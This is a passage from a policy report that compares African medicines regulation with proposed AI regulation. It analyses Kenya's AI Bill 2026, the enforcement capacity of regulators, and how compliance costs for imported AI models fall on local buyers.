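Some countries waited years for companies to submit a dossier, so even instant approval by every African regulator would have left a long gap. The median time between a company's first application and its last was 52 months for new drugs and 78 months for vaccines. Regulators were partly responsible because each country asked for a different dossier, and many also asked for a certificate from the first regulator, which often arrived late.

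The rest of the gap reflects small markets, which lower fees do little to change. *Regulatory performance of the East African Community joint assessment procedure* (Mashingia, Ngum and colleagues, 2023) lists what the region's regulators charged and how many applications they received in 2021. Rwanda charged $1,250 to review a generic and received 615 applications of all kinds. Burundi, with nearly as many people, charged nothing and received 68. Burundi is poorer, and its regulator had three reviewers to Rwanda's 15, so a company could expect fewer sales there and probably a slower decision.

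Ahonkhai and colleagues had complete records only for prequalification. For the first and last approvals, they depended on whatever their partners would share. Their sample also left out drugs that no company tried to register, because it contained only products that eventually arrived. Two cancer drugs, trastuzumab and bevacizumab, won American approval in 1998 and 2004. *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* (Mashingia, Ahonkhai and colleagues, 2020) reports that no country in the Community had registered either drug when Roche, their maker, applied there in 2015. A later audit, included in the review *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026), found that 28 percent of essential medicines were unregistered in Kenya, 40 percent in Uganda and 50 percent in Tanzania. Most of the products registered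 in those countries were not essential medicines.

Some of the delay comes from the time it takes to develop a generic and prove that it works like the original, not from regulators. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, a generic version of a new medicine took at least three to four years after the original's first approval to be prequalified, according to *Intellectual property licensing of therapeutics during the COVID-19 crisis*, but a generic of the COVID-19 drug nirmatrelvir/ritonavir took one year.

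### Substandard and falsified medicines

A substandard medicine fails to meet its approved specifications, while a falsified one deliberately misrepresents its contents, identity or source. In 2017, WHO estimated that about one in ten medical products in low- and middle-income countries was substandard or falsified. *Public health round-up* reports that WHO researchers reviewed more than 100 articles covering tests on 48,000 samples from 88 countries.

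The estimate is often repeated but rough. Most of the studies sampled malaria or tuberculosis medicines from shops in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to *A randomised survey of the quality of antibiotics and other essential medicines*. None took account of market share, so a bad brand that hardly anyone buys counted as much as the best-seller. Later reviews produced similar figures. Ozawa, Evans and colleagues (2018) estimated 13.6 percent in *Prevalence and Estimated Economic Burden of Substandard and Falsified Medicines*, and *Characterizing Medicine Quality by Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Levels* estimated 12.4 percent overall and 18.9 percent in Africa. These reviews probably share many of the same surveys, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

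Estimates of deaths are even less certain. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh started from the 10 percent figure and calculated that poor antibiotics may cause between 72,000 and 169,000 child deaths from pneumonia a year. If the true share of poor antibiotics is 5 percent rather than 10, the number of deaths would be roughly half as large.

In October 2022, WHO warned that four cough and cold syrups from an Indian company, Maiden Pharmaceuticals, contained the toxic industrial chemicals diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol. About 70 Gambian children, most of them under five, had died of kidney failure. The company denied wrongdoing, and the Indian government disputed the link between the syrups and the deaths. The Gambia had no laboratory that could test the syrups and had to send samples abroad. In 2023, a Gambian government inquiry found that the importer had not registered the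 syrups with the medicines regulator. Because nobody had filed a registration dossier, stricter review of dossiers would not have stopped the syrups, but port inspections and a working laboratory might have.

Some evidence suggests that careful review improves the quality of medicines patients get. In a 2008 survey of malaria medicines, 3 of 83 prequalified samples failed laboratory tests, compared with 29 of 48 others, according to *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines*. Better manufacturers are more likely to seek prequalification, so the review itself cannot account for the whole difference. But the scheme still helps buyers who cannot run tests find those manufacturers.

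Prequalification also appears to have widened access by lowering prices. Once Indian and other developing-country manufacturers could prove their quality, they could compete for donors' orders. An external assessment for WHO in 2019 multiplied the resulting price drops by the quantities sold and estimated savings of $826 million to $1.07 billion a year. The estimate includes some price falls that would have happened anyway, as the assessment acknowledges, but even a fraction of the total would be a large gain from a safety requirement.

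### How one regulator uses another's review

Under WHO's collaborative registration procedure, which began in 2012–13, a national regulator bases its decision on the review that WHO has already done. According to WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*, the company submits the same dossier that WHO approved, declares any differences, and consents to WHO sharing its confidential findings. WHO then puts its assessment, inspection and test results on a secure website for named officials at the national regulator. The regulator commits to deciding within 90 days and announcing the decision within another 30. It still charges its usual fee and can refuse the product. WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* describes a parallel route, in which the shared review comes from a strict regulator such as the EMA.

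MenAfriVac, a meningitis vaccine for Africa, went through an early version of this process. India's regulator licensed it in 2009 with technical help from Canada's. WHO prequalified it in less than six months and shared its reports with African regulators, several of which approved the vaccine in 2010. More than 215 million people have since received it, and meningitis cases have fallen sharply.

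Approval times fell in all three kinds of shared review that researchers have measured. The figures come from WHO (2017) and the 2019 external assessment, from Niyibizi and colleagues, and from GHTC's *New report credits WHO with reforms that accelerate access to health innovations*, which covers two dozen products.

| Whose review is shared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A strict regulator's, for WHO prequalification | 17 months on average | 6 months on average |
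| WHO's, for national approval | 1–2 years in Sub-Saharan Africa | Median of 79 days, 2013 to May 2017, all participating countries |
| A joint team's, in the East African Community | Median of 553 days in 2015 | Median of 259 days in 2023 |

Companies chose which products to send through the faster routes and where, and they may have chosen the easy ones. The products before and after were also different. Still, selection alone is unlikely to explain a fall from a year or more to under three months, especially when regulators were skipping work that used to take much of the time.

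Countries use the procedure unevenly, which the averages do not show. In 2017, regulators granted 123 approvals through it, compared with 15 in 2013. They finished 59 of the 2017 approvals within 90 days but took more than 120 days for 41. One country met the 90-day deadline for all 15 of its products, while another took more than 120 days for every product. The 2019 assessment attributes the delays to shortages of staff and skills, and to some national laws that hinder the procedure. Some regulators also misuse WHO prequalification by requiring it for products the scheme does not cover, which has delayed vaccines or kept them out of countries such as Cambodia.

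### Joint reviews in East Africa

The East African Community's members began reviewing medicines together in 2015. A company files one application with Tanzania's regulator. Two national regulators assess the dossier in turn, then all the members' regulators meet to discuss it and send the company questions, for up to three rounds. If they recommend the product, the company applies to each country separately and pays that country's fee, and each regulator is supposed to decide within 90 working days.

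Roche's two cancer drugs were the first to go through the joint process, and Tanzania registered them within four months of the application, compared with a previous regional average of about two years. Purely national reviews also got faster once the countries adopted a common dossier. In Kenya they went from roughly 24 months to between 8 and 14, although the earlier figure comes from past applicants' estimates, and many of the people reporting the improvement had run the programme.

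Progress since then has been less steady than the fall from 553 to 259 days suggests. Mashingia, Ngum and colleagues examined the 69 products that the joint reviewers recommended between 2018 and 2021.

| Year of recommendation | Median time from application |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 933 days |
| 2019 | 311 days |
| 2020 | 274 days |
| 2021 | 606 days |

The target was 465 days. Medians like these jump when a few old cases close in the same year, and some companies had taken years to answer questions on applications from 2015 and 2017. The reviewers caused other delays. Tanzania's regulator had too few staff to check incoming dossiers, and in 2020 the Community's secretariat took a median of 140 days to send approval letters. Over the first ten review sessions, companies accounted for 170 of the 372 days that a typical application took.

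After a joint recommendation, each country must still register the medicine before it can be sold. Niyibizi and colleagues report that this took a median of seven months, against a target of three. Roche registered its cancer drugs in only three countries. By 2019, just one of the 36 recommended products, the cancer drug cetuximab, had reached five of the region's regulators. Joint review removed the repeated assessments, but Burundi's market remained small.

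Some manufacturers complained that the joint reviewers were too strict. The reviewers refused to waive proof that a generic delivers the same amount of drug into the blood as the original (bioequivalence), while a few national regulators had been approving certain generics without it.

### The African Medicines Agency in 2026

The African Union wants to extend this kind of sharing to the whole continent. The treaty for its African Medicines Agency came into force in November 2021. The agency opened its headquarters in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2024, and in January 2026 it formally took over the programme that had supported East Africa's joint reviews and similar ones, according to EMA's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*. By late October 2026, 34 of the Union's 55 members had ratified the treaty, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026).

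The African Medicines Agency leaves the decision on each product to national regulators. Its head, Delese Mimi Darko, told Health Policy Watch that it would concentrate on complex products, vaccines and products of public health importance. It inaugurated seven expert committees in October 2026, including one for medical devices, diagnostics and emerging technologies, according to allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation* (2026). Only ten African regulators have reached level 3 on WHO's four-level scale, the level that marks a stable, well-functioning regulator. Many of the others will therefore have more to gain from the agency's reviews and less capacity to check them.

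In a trial run between November 2023 and October 2025, expert committees assessed 21 products for the whole continent. They listed 12 as suitable and rejected two, and companies withdrew the other seven. After the listings, countries in four African regions approved some of the products in under three months, a few of them in two weeks, according to DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*. Some of those countries had previously taken 24 to 48 months. SAHPRA's *African Medicines Agency (AMA) Continental Listing Procedure* (2026) announces that South Africa's regulator has since set up its own route for using the agency's assessments.

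The fastest recent approvals were for lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection. The FDA approved it in June 2025. Zambia's regulator used reviews by regulators that WHO trusts and approved it that November after 12 working days. Zimbabwe's regulator followed after 18 working days (allAfrica, *Lenacapavir Approved in Zambia and Zimbabwe in Record Time*). Zambia and Eswatini were the second and third countries to introduce it, according to the health charity CHAI (2026). AVAC's *Lenacapavir Regulatory Approvals* (2026) lists 18 approvals worldwide by July 2026, with seven pending.

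Lenacapavir was an unusually favourable case. Donors had promised to buy it, and the manufacturer, Gilead, planned to file by the end of 2025 in 18 countries that have about 70 percent of the HIV burden in the region covered by its generic licences, according to the University of Liverpool. Companies do not usually file that fast in so many poor countries. Supply became the next obstacle. By April 2026 eight African countries had introduced the injection but had started only about 11,000 people on it, and aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges* reports that shortages continued as the numbers grew.

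All these schemes kept prior approval compulsory but shortened the wait for it. The shorter wait matters a good deal under the break-even formula, where delay accounts for most of the harm from a slow review. There is less evidence that safety held up. The joint reviewers kept the bioequivalence requirement and the continental experts rejected some products, but Niyibizi and colleagues found almost no research on how shared review has affected patients' health.

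### How far an AI model resembles a medicine

Shared review works because the product stays the same. A tablet on sale in Kampala should match the one in the trial, and a laboratory can check that it does. *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* explains that WHO's shared procedure for diagnostic tests, which dates from 2019, requires the same version, factory, design, component suppliers and instructions for use. But a provider can update an AI model several times a year, and a clinic that uses it over the internet may not notice. Vaccines already present a mild form of this problem. Manufacturers change them more often than they change medicines, and some have avoided WHO's shared procedure because it handles changes badly.

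A malaria drug that arrives four years late still cures malaria, but an AI model that waits two years for approval may be far behind current models, or its provider may have stopped offering it. A regulator could approve a range of versions of a tool and repeat a short test after each update, but this would require staff to run the tests.

A medicine also has a short list of approved uses, though doctors sometimes prescribe it for others. A regulator could treat a triage chatbot much like a medicine, since it has one task and one kind of patient. The general-purpose model underneath it has no list of approved uses and can also draft letters or mark essays, so approving the model would do little to show whether the chatbot should be approved.

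Medicines regulators also agree on what counts as proof. For a generic, a small study can answer the main question, which is whether it behaves in the body like the original. No comparable test exists for a triage chatbot, and even the large trial at Penda's clinics was inconclusive. Without an agreed test, one country's approval is less useful to another. Many chatbots will have no foreign approval to share at all, because a local start-up built them for local languages and diseases. Medical researchers have begun to discuss whether WHO should prequalify medical AI, as in *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device*, and proposals to rely on foreign AI assessments will face the same objections. The 2019 assessment for WHO found that many countries still did not regulate medical devices, the category that a triage chatbot would probably fall into.

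The experience with drug companies' delays probably applies better to AI. If 20 African governments each demand a different AI safety file, foreign providers will probably start with the countries where the market justifies the work, as drug companies did. A common file would help, but the smallest markets might still go without, as Burundi did after the joint reviews.

Foreign evidence on medicines leaves gaps, as it does for AI tools that nobody abroad has tested on local languages and diseases. African regulators could not use one tuberculosis treatment because its makers had never tested it in patients with HIV, who make up a large share of tuberculosis patients in Africa.

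Prior approval also works only on products that reach the regulator. The Gambian syrups entered the country without registration, although they had to come through a port. General-purpose chatbots on nurses' own phones do not pass through any such checkpoint, and slow approval of a clinic's official tool might push more nurses to use them.

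## What new AI laws and bills require of local firms, and whether regulators can enforce them

By the World Bank's count in mid-2026, six economies outside the European Union had passed an AI law that applies across sectors: Japan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Taiwan and Viet Nam in 2025, and Uzbekistan in 2026. None is low-income, and the laws are too new for anyone to know how well governments enforce them.

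Other countries have considered bills. Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Commission (Establishment) Bill, 2025 (SB731)* reports that Nigeria's Senate received a bill in February 2025 that would create a national AI commission. In mid-2026 the World Bank still listed Nigeria and Brazil among the countries debating a general law, although Brazil's Senate had passed a bill in December 2024. In Pakistan, a senator proposed fines running to billions of rupees, according to The News' *Senate bill seeks to regulate AI, proposes billion-rupee fines*. The Senate of Pakistan's *Bill Summary* records that the committee neither passed nor rejected the bill, which then lapsed.

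### The European template and its delay

Most of the new laws borrow from the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into tiers by risk. The Act bans a few uses, such as subliminal manipulation, and requires safeguards for certain systems in health, finance, employment and policing. Kazakhstan, South Korea and Viet Nam also use tiers. South Korea imposes duties similar to the EU's on AI in sectors such as health but bans no uses outright, while Kazakhstan adds duties for highly autonomous systems.

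The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems, the part of the Act that other countries copy most. In June 2026 the Council of the EU approved amendments that moved the deadline for most of these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into other products. Disclosure duties for deployers still took effect in August 2026. Companies had lobbied for relief, the technical standards and official guidance were late, and national governments found the Act hard to put into practice. More than 40 civil society organizations objected that the changes weakened fundamental rights.

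Until at least the end of 2027, the delay weakens a common argument for copying Europe, which is that foreign companies will already have complied there and can reuse the work. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. A government that brought European-style rules into force in early 2027 would require more of its own lenders than Europe then required of its banks. Its regulator would also have few European reviews of lending or hiring software to rely on, because Europe's own rules would not yet apply. By contrast, Zambia cleared lenacapavir in 12 working days because other regulators had already reviewed the drug.

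### Kenya's bill, as written

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 shows what the European design would require of firms in a lower-middle-income country. Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, sponsored the bill. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), the bill appeared on 19 February and had its first reading on 2 April, and the Senate's technology committee was due to report by 2 May.

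The committee took until October, then rejected the bill because it found the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). On 4 December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the committee had recommended the Senate not proceed until Kenya has a national AI policy. The government had taken comments on a draft of that policy until 4 August (allAfrica, 2026, *Kenya*). The bill is therefore unlikely to pass in its present form, but a later Kenyan law could well reuse much of it.

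The bill would create an AI Commissioner to classify systems into four tiers. Unacceptable-risk systems would be illegal. The high-risk tier covers AI in critical sectors, and the bill names finance, employment, security, farming, health care, education and public administration. The other two tiers are limited risk and minimal risk. The high-risk list includes all five priority sectors of Kenya's AI strategy, so the bill, read literally, would put its heaviest duties on most of the AI that the government wants people to adopt.

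Its definitions section describes high-risk systems more narrowly, as those that pose significant risks to health, safety, rights or welfare, "as prescribed by regulations". Software that reminds patients of appointments is high-risk under the list of sectors but perhaps not under this definition, and clinics would not know which applied until the minister wrote the regulations.

Press reports disagree about whether a firm would need permission to use a high-risk system. TechCabal's *Kenya moves to criminalise unapproved “high-risk” AI deployment* (2026) quotes a clause that forbids such use "without the approval of the commission", with up to three years in prison. The bill's text, which the law firm Oraro & Company Advocates reproduces in a clause-by-clause commentary, contains no such rule or commission, and its longest prison term is two years, so the quoted clause may come from a different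 draft. Ngugi mentions fines based on turnover and a separate AI Authority, but neither is in the text. The bill would let the Commissioner impose administrative fines, but it leaves their size to regulations.

Under the bill, a firm would assess its own system and could then start using it. The Commissioner must review the assessments of systems used in the public sector, but the bill doesn't specify whether a public body such as a county hospital would have to wait for the result before using a system. If it would, public hospitals would need something close to prior approval, while private clinics would not.

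### What a clinic chain and a small lender would have to do

Suppose a chain of clinics uses a triage chatbot and a small lender uses AI to screen loan applicants, and both tools run on a foreign company's model. The bill would require the following (five million shillings is about $38,000).

| Duty | Clinic chain | Small lender | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks and effects on human rights before use, and reduce the risks | Find out which patients the chatbot misjudges; let a clinician overrule it | Check whether the software wrongly refuses certain groups | 5 million shillings, two years in prison, or both |
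| Keep records for five years of inputs, training data, outputs and performance | Store patients' questions and the chatbot's answers; obtain training records from the foreign company | Store applications and scores; obtain the same training records | Not clearly stated |
| Disclose the system's purpose, its limits, the degree of automation and the steps taken against bias (all tiers) | Tell patients | Tell applicants | 1 million shillings, six months, or both |
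| Let people contest automated decisions that seriously affect them | Offer a clinician's review | Offer a loan officer's review | 1 million shillings, six months, or both |
| Assess effects on jobs, if likely, and offset them, for instance by retraining | Applies if the chatbot replaces reception staff | Applies if the software replaces loan officers | 5 million shillings, two years, or both |
| Report to the Commissioner every year (providers of high-risk systems only) | Applies if the chatbot carries the chain's own name | Applies if the software carries the lender's own name | 1 million shillings, six months, or both |

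The training records would be the hardest to produce. Neither the clinics nor the lender has seen the data the foreign company used, and the company has little reason to hand it over. The bill puts the duty on "a provider or deployer" without dividing the work between them. A sensible regulator would ask the company for the training records and the clinics for the conversations, but the bill doesn't guarantee this.

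The last row depends on how the bill defines a provider. The term covers anyone who has an AI system developed and puts it into service under their own name, so a clinic chain that names the chatbot after itself would have to file annual reports that it could avoid by keeping the original name. The definition of a deployer is also broader than it first appears. It exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, but a nurse who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a patient is using it professionally, so either the nurse or the clinic might have to make the disclosures without knowing it.

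Parts of the bill would need redrafting before anyone could enforce them. The bill defines a "user" to include anyone a system affects, then requires users to provide the right to contest an automated decision. Read literally, this would require a borrower who was refused a loan to provide that right, as well as the lender. The text that Oraro & Company Advocates reproduces also attaches the penalties to section 34, which deals with public bodies, although the offences are in clause 35. A court might overlook the mistake, but a defence lawyer would raise it.

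### The case against the bill and the case for it

Most published criticism of Kenya's AI bill concerns small firms, of which the country has about 7.4 million. Oraro & Company Advocates' *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), an alert for clients, argues that the bill classifies AI by sector rather than by use. A large bank that decides loans by AI and a small finance firm that uses AI for bookkeeping could therefore face the same assessments. The EU's AI Act names particular uses within a sector, such as judging a person's creditworthiness, and bookkeeping is not among them.

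The alert also objects that firms of any size would have to make disclosures about any AI tool, however harmless. A shop that answers customers through an automated WhatsApp account could easily tell them they are talking to software, but it would find it harder to explain what anyone had done to "identify, mitigate and monitor biases" in a product it bought ready-made. A small firm could also have to answer to the data protection commissioner, the Communications Authority, the central bank, the competition regulator and the new office.

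The firm is less consistent about penalties. Its clause-by-clause commentary calls them "reasonable and proportionate", while its alert treats them as a disproportionate risk to small businesses, which would have no explicit good-faith defence. Company directors have more protection than the alert implies, because a director is guilty only if he or she knew of the offence and failed to exercise due diligence. This protects honest directors, but it also makes it safer for directors not to ask what software the company is using.

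Nyongesa (2026), in *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, warns that a student who uses AI to write code or launch a small project could fall under rules meant for billion-dollar companies. The bill's exemption for personal use probably covers coursework, but it would not cover an app the student offers to the public. Ngugi points out that much of Kenya's AI industry consists of start-ups adapting free tools on thin margins.

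Exempting small firms would go too far the other way. A small lender can refuse people unfairly as easily as a large one, and the start-up behind a triage chatbot may have five employees. The better reform is to base the duties on what the system decides, so that firms of any size must complete the assessments for loan decisions but not for bookkeeping.

Another critique, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027* (Latif, 2026), a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi, suggests that the senator considered harm to individuals but not to Kenya as a whole. The complaint is fair for a country that imports AI, because the bill lets officials enter premises and demand records but doesn't require a foreign provider to appoint an accountable representative in Kenya.

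According to Nyarangi (2026), in *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*, Nyamu wants a dedicated office because she believes neither the data protection law nor the science and innovation law covers AI adequately. For example, a chatbot that gives a nurse the wrong dose may not break any privacy rule. iAfrica reports that on 6 February, two weeks before the bill appeared, the High Court issued an order in response to an urgent petition, which argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatens privacy and equality. Monyango, in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*, wants institutions to remain answerable when software influences hiring, lending and insurance.

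Kenya's history supports the bill's sponsor. The rules for M-Pesa did not cover phone lenders, which Kenya began to regulate only in 2022. AI lending could open a similar gap, and Ngugi notes that rejecting the bill would not close it. But Kenya's regulation of phone lenders also shows that a rule for one industry can close a gap without a law covering every use of AI.

### Lighter designs

Japan passed a general AI law in May 2025 that imposes no penalties. The government relies instead on naming companies that behave badly and on existing laws for each industry. Public naming would probably work on a company like Safaricom, which has millions of customers and depends on its licences, but it would do little to deter an anonymous loan app that can quickly reappear under another name.

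India has no general AI law. Its technology ministry published guidelines in November 2025 that rely on existing laws and voluntary commitments. Kenya currently takes a similar approach, relying on the Data Protection Act and industry-specific rules.

Existing laws already apply to both firms in the example. The Data Protection Act requires a data protection impact assessment for some uses of personal data, and the central bank can set conditions on how digital lenders use software, as it once did by letter for M-Pesa. Such rules take less time to write than an Act, and the inspectors already know the industry. But each regulator must learn about AI separately, and some tools fall under none of them. For example, a farming chatbot that recommends the wrong pesticide handles no medical or financial data and may not handle personal data.

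The World Bank recommends starting with voluntary standards, of which more than 800 exist or are in preparation. A clinic, for example, can use them to assess a chatbot at no cost to the regulator. But few people from developing countries help write them, because the work takes a great deal of time and large companies dominate it. Firms are also free to ignore the standards, and some adopt them only on paper.

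Guidance without penalties may still be useful. In the Bank's survey of governments, about 43 percent of the lower-income group, or roughly ten of 24, said a lack of policies, guidelines or standards limited their own use of AI. Officials who are unsure what the rules allow can delay a project as effectively as a ban. A short document setting out what they may do would help them and wouldn't need inspectors to enforce it.

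### Budgets and staff

In most lower-income economies, the nearest thing to an AI regulator is the data protection authority, and these authorities are short of money. The World Bank reports that 43 percent of them in low-income countries strongly disagree that their budgets are adequate, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. It also reports that scores for putting rules into practice are lower than scores for having them in law. Rwanda's AI policy is among the most developed in Africa, but the Bank reports that the country has raised only part of the money the policy needs.

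Kenya's regulators are more active than most. In 2023 its data protection commissioner fined a digital lender about 3 million shillings for misusing people's contact details. But the AI bill would make a new AI commissioner responsible for classifying and auditing systems, reviewing public bodies' assessments, investigating complaints, keeping a public register, running supervised trials and teaching the public about AI in every county.

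If each of Kenya's 47 counties ran five high-risk systems, and one official needed three weeks to review each system's assessment, the first round of reviews would take 705 weeks of work. That would occupy 15 people for a year of 47 working weeks, before anyone had inspected a private clinic or lender. Banks and phone companies also want to hire the people qualified to do this work. The Commissioner would need a relevant master's degree, ten years' experience in the field and ten years in management.

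The office would get its money mainly from Parliament's annual budget and from grants. The bill also allows regulations to set fees, which could give the office its own income, like the licence fees that Sri Lanka's telecommunications commission could spend. But a fee large enough to fund the office would add to the costs of the small firms that the committee wanted to protect.

### What an unenforced rule does

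A firm that cares only about money compares the cost of obeying a rule with the expected fine for breaking it, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose the assessments and records cost a lender 1 million shillings and the fine is the bill's maximum of 5 million. Breaking the rule is cheaper if the chance of being caught is below 20 percent. If the office can check one firm in 100, the expected fine is 50,000 shillings.

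Many firms don't calculate like this. A clinic chain with foreign donors has auditors who ask whether it obeys the law, and a listed bank has a legal department. These firms will comply, or give up the tool if compliance costs more than the tool is worth. They are also the firms most likely to have checked the tool without being required to.

Suppose 100 careful firms and 100 careless ones use an AI tool. Each year, a careful firm has a 2 percent chance of a serious failure and a careless one has a 10 percent chance. An expensive rule that nobody enforces leads 60 of the careful firms to stop using the tool, while the careless firms keep using it as before.

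| Situation | Careful firms using the tool | Careless firms using the tool | Expected serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Expensive rule, no enforcement | 40 | 100 | 10.8 |
| Cheap rule; inspectors bring half the careless firms up to the careful standard | 100 | 100 | 8 |

The unenforced rule cuts users by 30 percent and failures by only 10 percent. Even if the paperwork made the remaining 40 careful firms perfectly safe, 10 failures would remain. The cheap rule prevents more harm without losing any users, but only because inspectors focus on the careless firms.

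The cough syrups in The Gambia, for example, were unregistered, so stricter registration requirements would have cost other importers money without affecting the firm that brought the syrups in.

An unenforced rule still has some value. It gives a court or regulator grounds to act after a disaster, and it helps a hospital demand safer terms from a supplier. Complaints can also substitute for inspections, though they would work better for lending than for health care. A borrower who receives threatening messages has good reason to report the lender, but a patient whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured may never find out.

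Kenya's bill would make careless firms hard to find. It requires the Commissioner to keep a register of high-risk systems but doesn't require firms to register them. Much of the Commissioner's information would come from the annual reports of providers that obey the law, so inspectors who used those reports to choose which firms to visit would mostly visit careful ones.

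## Who pays when an imported model must comply

Under Kenya's AI bill, a clinic could be required to provide records that only an American company holds. Any country that regulates imported AI faces the same difficulty, because the firm the law holds responsible, the firm able to comply and the people who pay may all be different.

### Who owes each duty, and who can perform it

The Nairobi start-up often gets the American company's model through a cloud company, which resells access along with storage and billing. The start-up adds Kenyan treatment guidelines and sells the triage chatbot to clinics. The clinic usually has a contract only with the start-up, and the start-up may have one only with the cloud company. In that case, neither can make the model company answer questions.

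| Duty | Who usually owes it | Who can perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | The model company | The model company, or a government laboratory to which it gives access |
| Technical documents, including training records | The start-up, as provider of the chatbot; under Kenya's bill, possibly the clinic too | The model company for the training records; the start-up for whatever it added |
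| Appointing a local representative | The foreign company, where the law requires one | The foreign company, perhaps through its reseller |
| Impact assessment | The clinic, often with the start-up | The clinic and the start-up, if they know the model's weaknesses |
| Human oversight | The clinic | The clinic |
| Keeping data in the country | Whoever holds the data, usually the clinic or the start-up | The cloud company, if it has a local data centre; otherwise a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines |

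Technical documents cause the most trouble. The clinic can ask the start-up for them, and the start-up can ask the reseller, but neither has them. A clinic that pays $600 a year has no bargaining power with the model company. The World Bank notes that governments may not require private vendors to open their code or data to outside auditors. It describes a 67-year-old widow who lost her subsidized grain because a government's AI system confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and civil society groups later found thousands of similar errors. Nobody had paid for proper checks, so the mistakes harmed the people who relied on the benefits.

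The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to give the firms that build on them documents explaining what the models can and cannot do. The European Commission had not yet written its guidelines on responsibilities along the AI supply chain when it published its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). A Nairobi start-up with no European customers has no obvious regulator to complain to if the documents never arrive. But once the model company has written them for Europe, sending a copy to Nairobi costs it almost nothing.

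Governments often have little power over a foreign company. Italy's data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition firm, €20 million for unlawfully processing the data of people in Italy. According to the World Bank, the fine remains unenforced and Clearview has not deleted the data. The Philippines had more success in January 2026, when it blocked xAI's assistant Grok over nonconsensual sexually explicit images. It lifted the block five days later, after xAI added safeguards. xAI presumably had enough Filipino users to make adding them worthwhile, and a block by a much smaller country would have put less pressure on the company.

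A government that cannot reach the model company may be tempted to hold a local firm responsible instead. Oraro & Company Advocates give the example of a small Kenyan business that could be liable for a misleading image it made with another company's AI tool. The business can reasonably be expected to check the image before publishing it, but it cannot inspect the tool, so requiring it to document the tool would create paperwork without making anyone safer.

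### How much of the cost reaches the buyer

Suppose a rule adds $60 a year to the cost of supplying each clinic with the chatbot. In a competitive market, buyers and sellers split that cost the same way whichever of them the law requires to comply. A seller that must comply raises its price, while a clinic that must comply is willing to pay less for the chatbot, so the seller has to lower its price to keep the sale.

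The split depends on elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers cut what they offer when the amount they keep falls by 1 percent. Treating both as positive numbers,

*buyers' share of the cost = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)*

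The formula holds because purchases and sales must fall by the same amount. Buyers cut back in proportion to their share of the cost times the demand elasticity, and sellers in proportion to the remaining share times the supply elasticity. These cuts are equal only at the split the formula gives, so the side that can more easily go elsewhere pays less.

If the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1, buyers and the seller each pay $30 of the $60 cost. Buyers in a small importing country pay a much larger share. Kenyan clinics account for a tiny part of a model company's sales, and the company can sell the same computing time elsewhere at the world price, so it has no reason to accept much less from Kenya. With a supply elasticity of 50 and a demand elasticity of 1, buyers pay 50/51 of the cost, or about $59. The start-up, by contrast, sells only in Kenya, so it may absorb some of its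 own compliance costs through lower profits or wages.

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), the cost study behind the EU's AI Act, assumed that developers, deployers and end users would ultimately share the costs equally. A later study for the UK government points out that this work did not analyse how much of their costs firms pass on to consumers. Equal shares might be roughly right for Europe, a market too large for any big provider to replace easily, but they would probably understate the buyers' share in Kenya.

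Few companies sell frontier models, so the competitive formula may not hold. Suppose only one company sells the chatbot, it spends $200 to supply each clinic, and no clinic would pay more than $1,000. If the number of buyers falls steadily as the price rises, the most profitable price is halfway between those figures, or $600. If a rule raises the company's cost to $260, the most profitable price rises to $630, so clinics pay half of the extra $60. The company pays the other half because a larger price increase would lose it too many customers.

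If instead every 1 percent rise in price lost the company 1.5 percent of its customers, however high the price already was, its most profitable price would be three times its cost. It would still charge $600 at first, but the same compliance rule would push the price to $780, three times the new cost. A company with market power may therefore absorb part of a compliance cost or raise its price by more than that cost, depending on how quickly buyers give up the product as its price rises. Rival models, including open-weight ones that a start-up can run itself, limit how much any one company can charge.

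Many providers charge the same price for model access everywhere. Suppose a provider sells $20 million of access a year in one country and $20 billion worldwide, and the country's rules cost it $1 million a year. The provider would have to raise prices by 5 percent to recover that from local customers alone, but by only 0.005 percent to recover it from all customers, and people in other countries would then pay nearly all of it. The importing country benefits from this as long as the provider stays, but a provider that keeps one world price cannot recover the cost locally, which gives it more reason to leave.

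### Fixed costs and small suppliers

The pass-through formula applies to costs that grow with each sale. A fixed cost doesn't change the most profitable price in the short run, because the firm owes it however much it sells. The firm either earns enough to cover the cost or stops offering the product.

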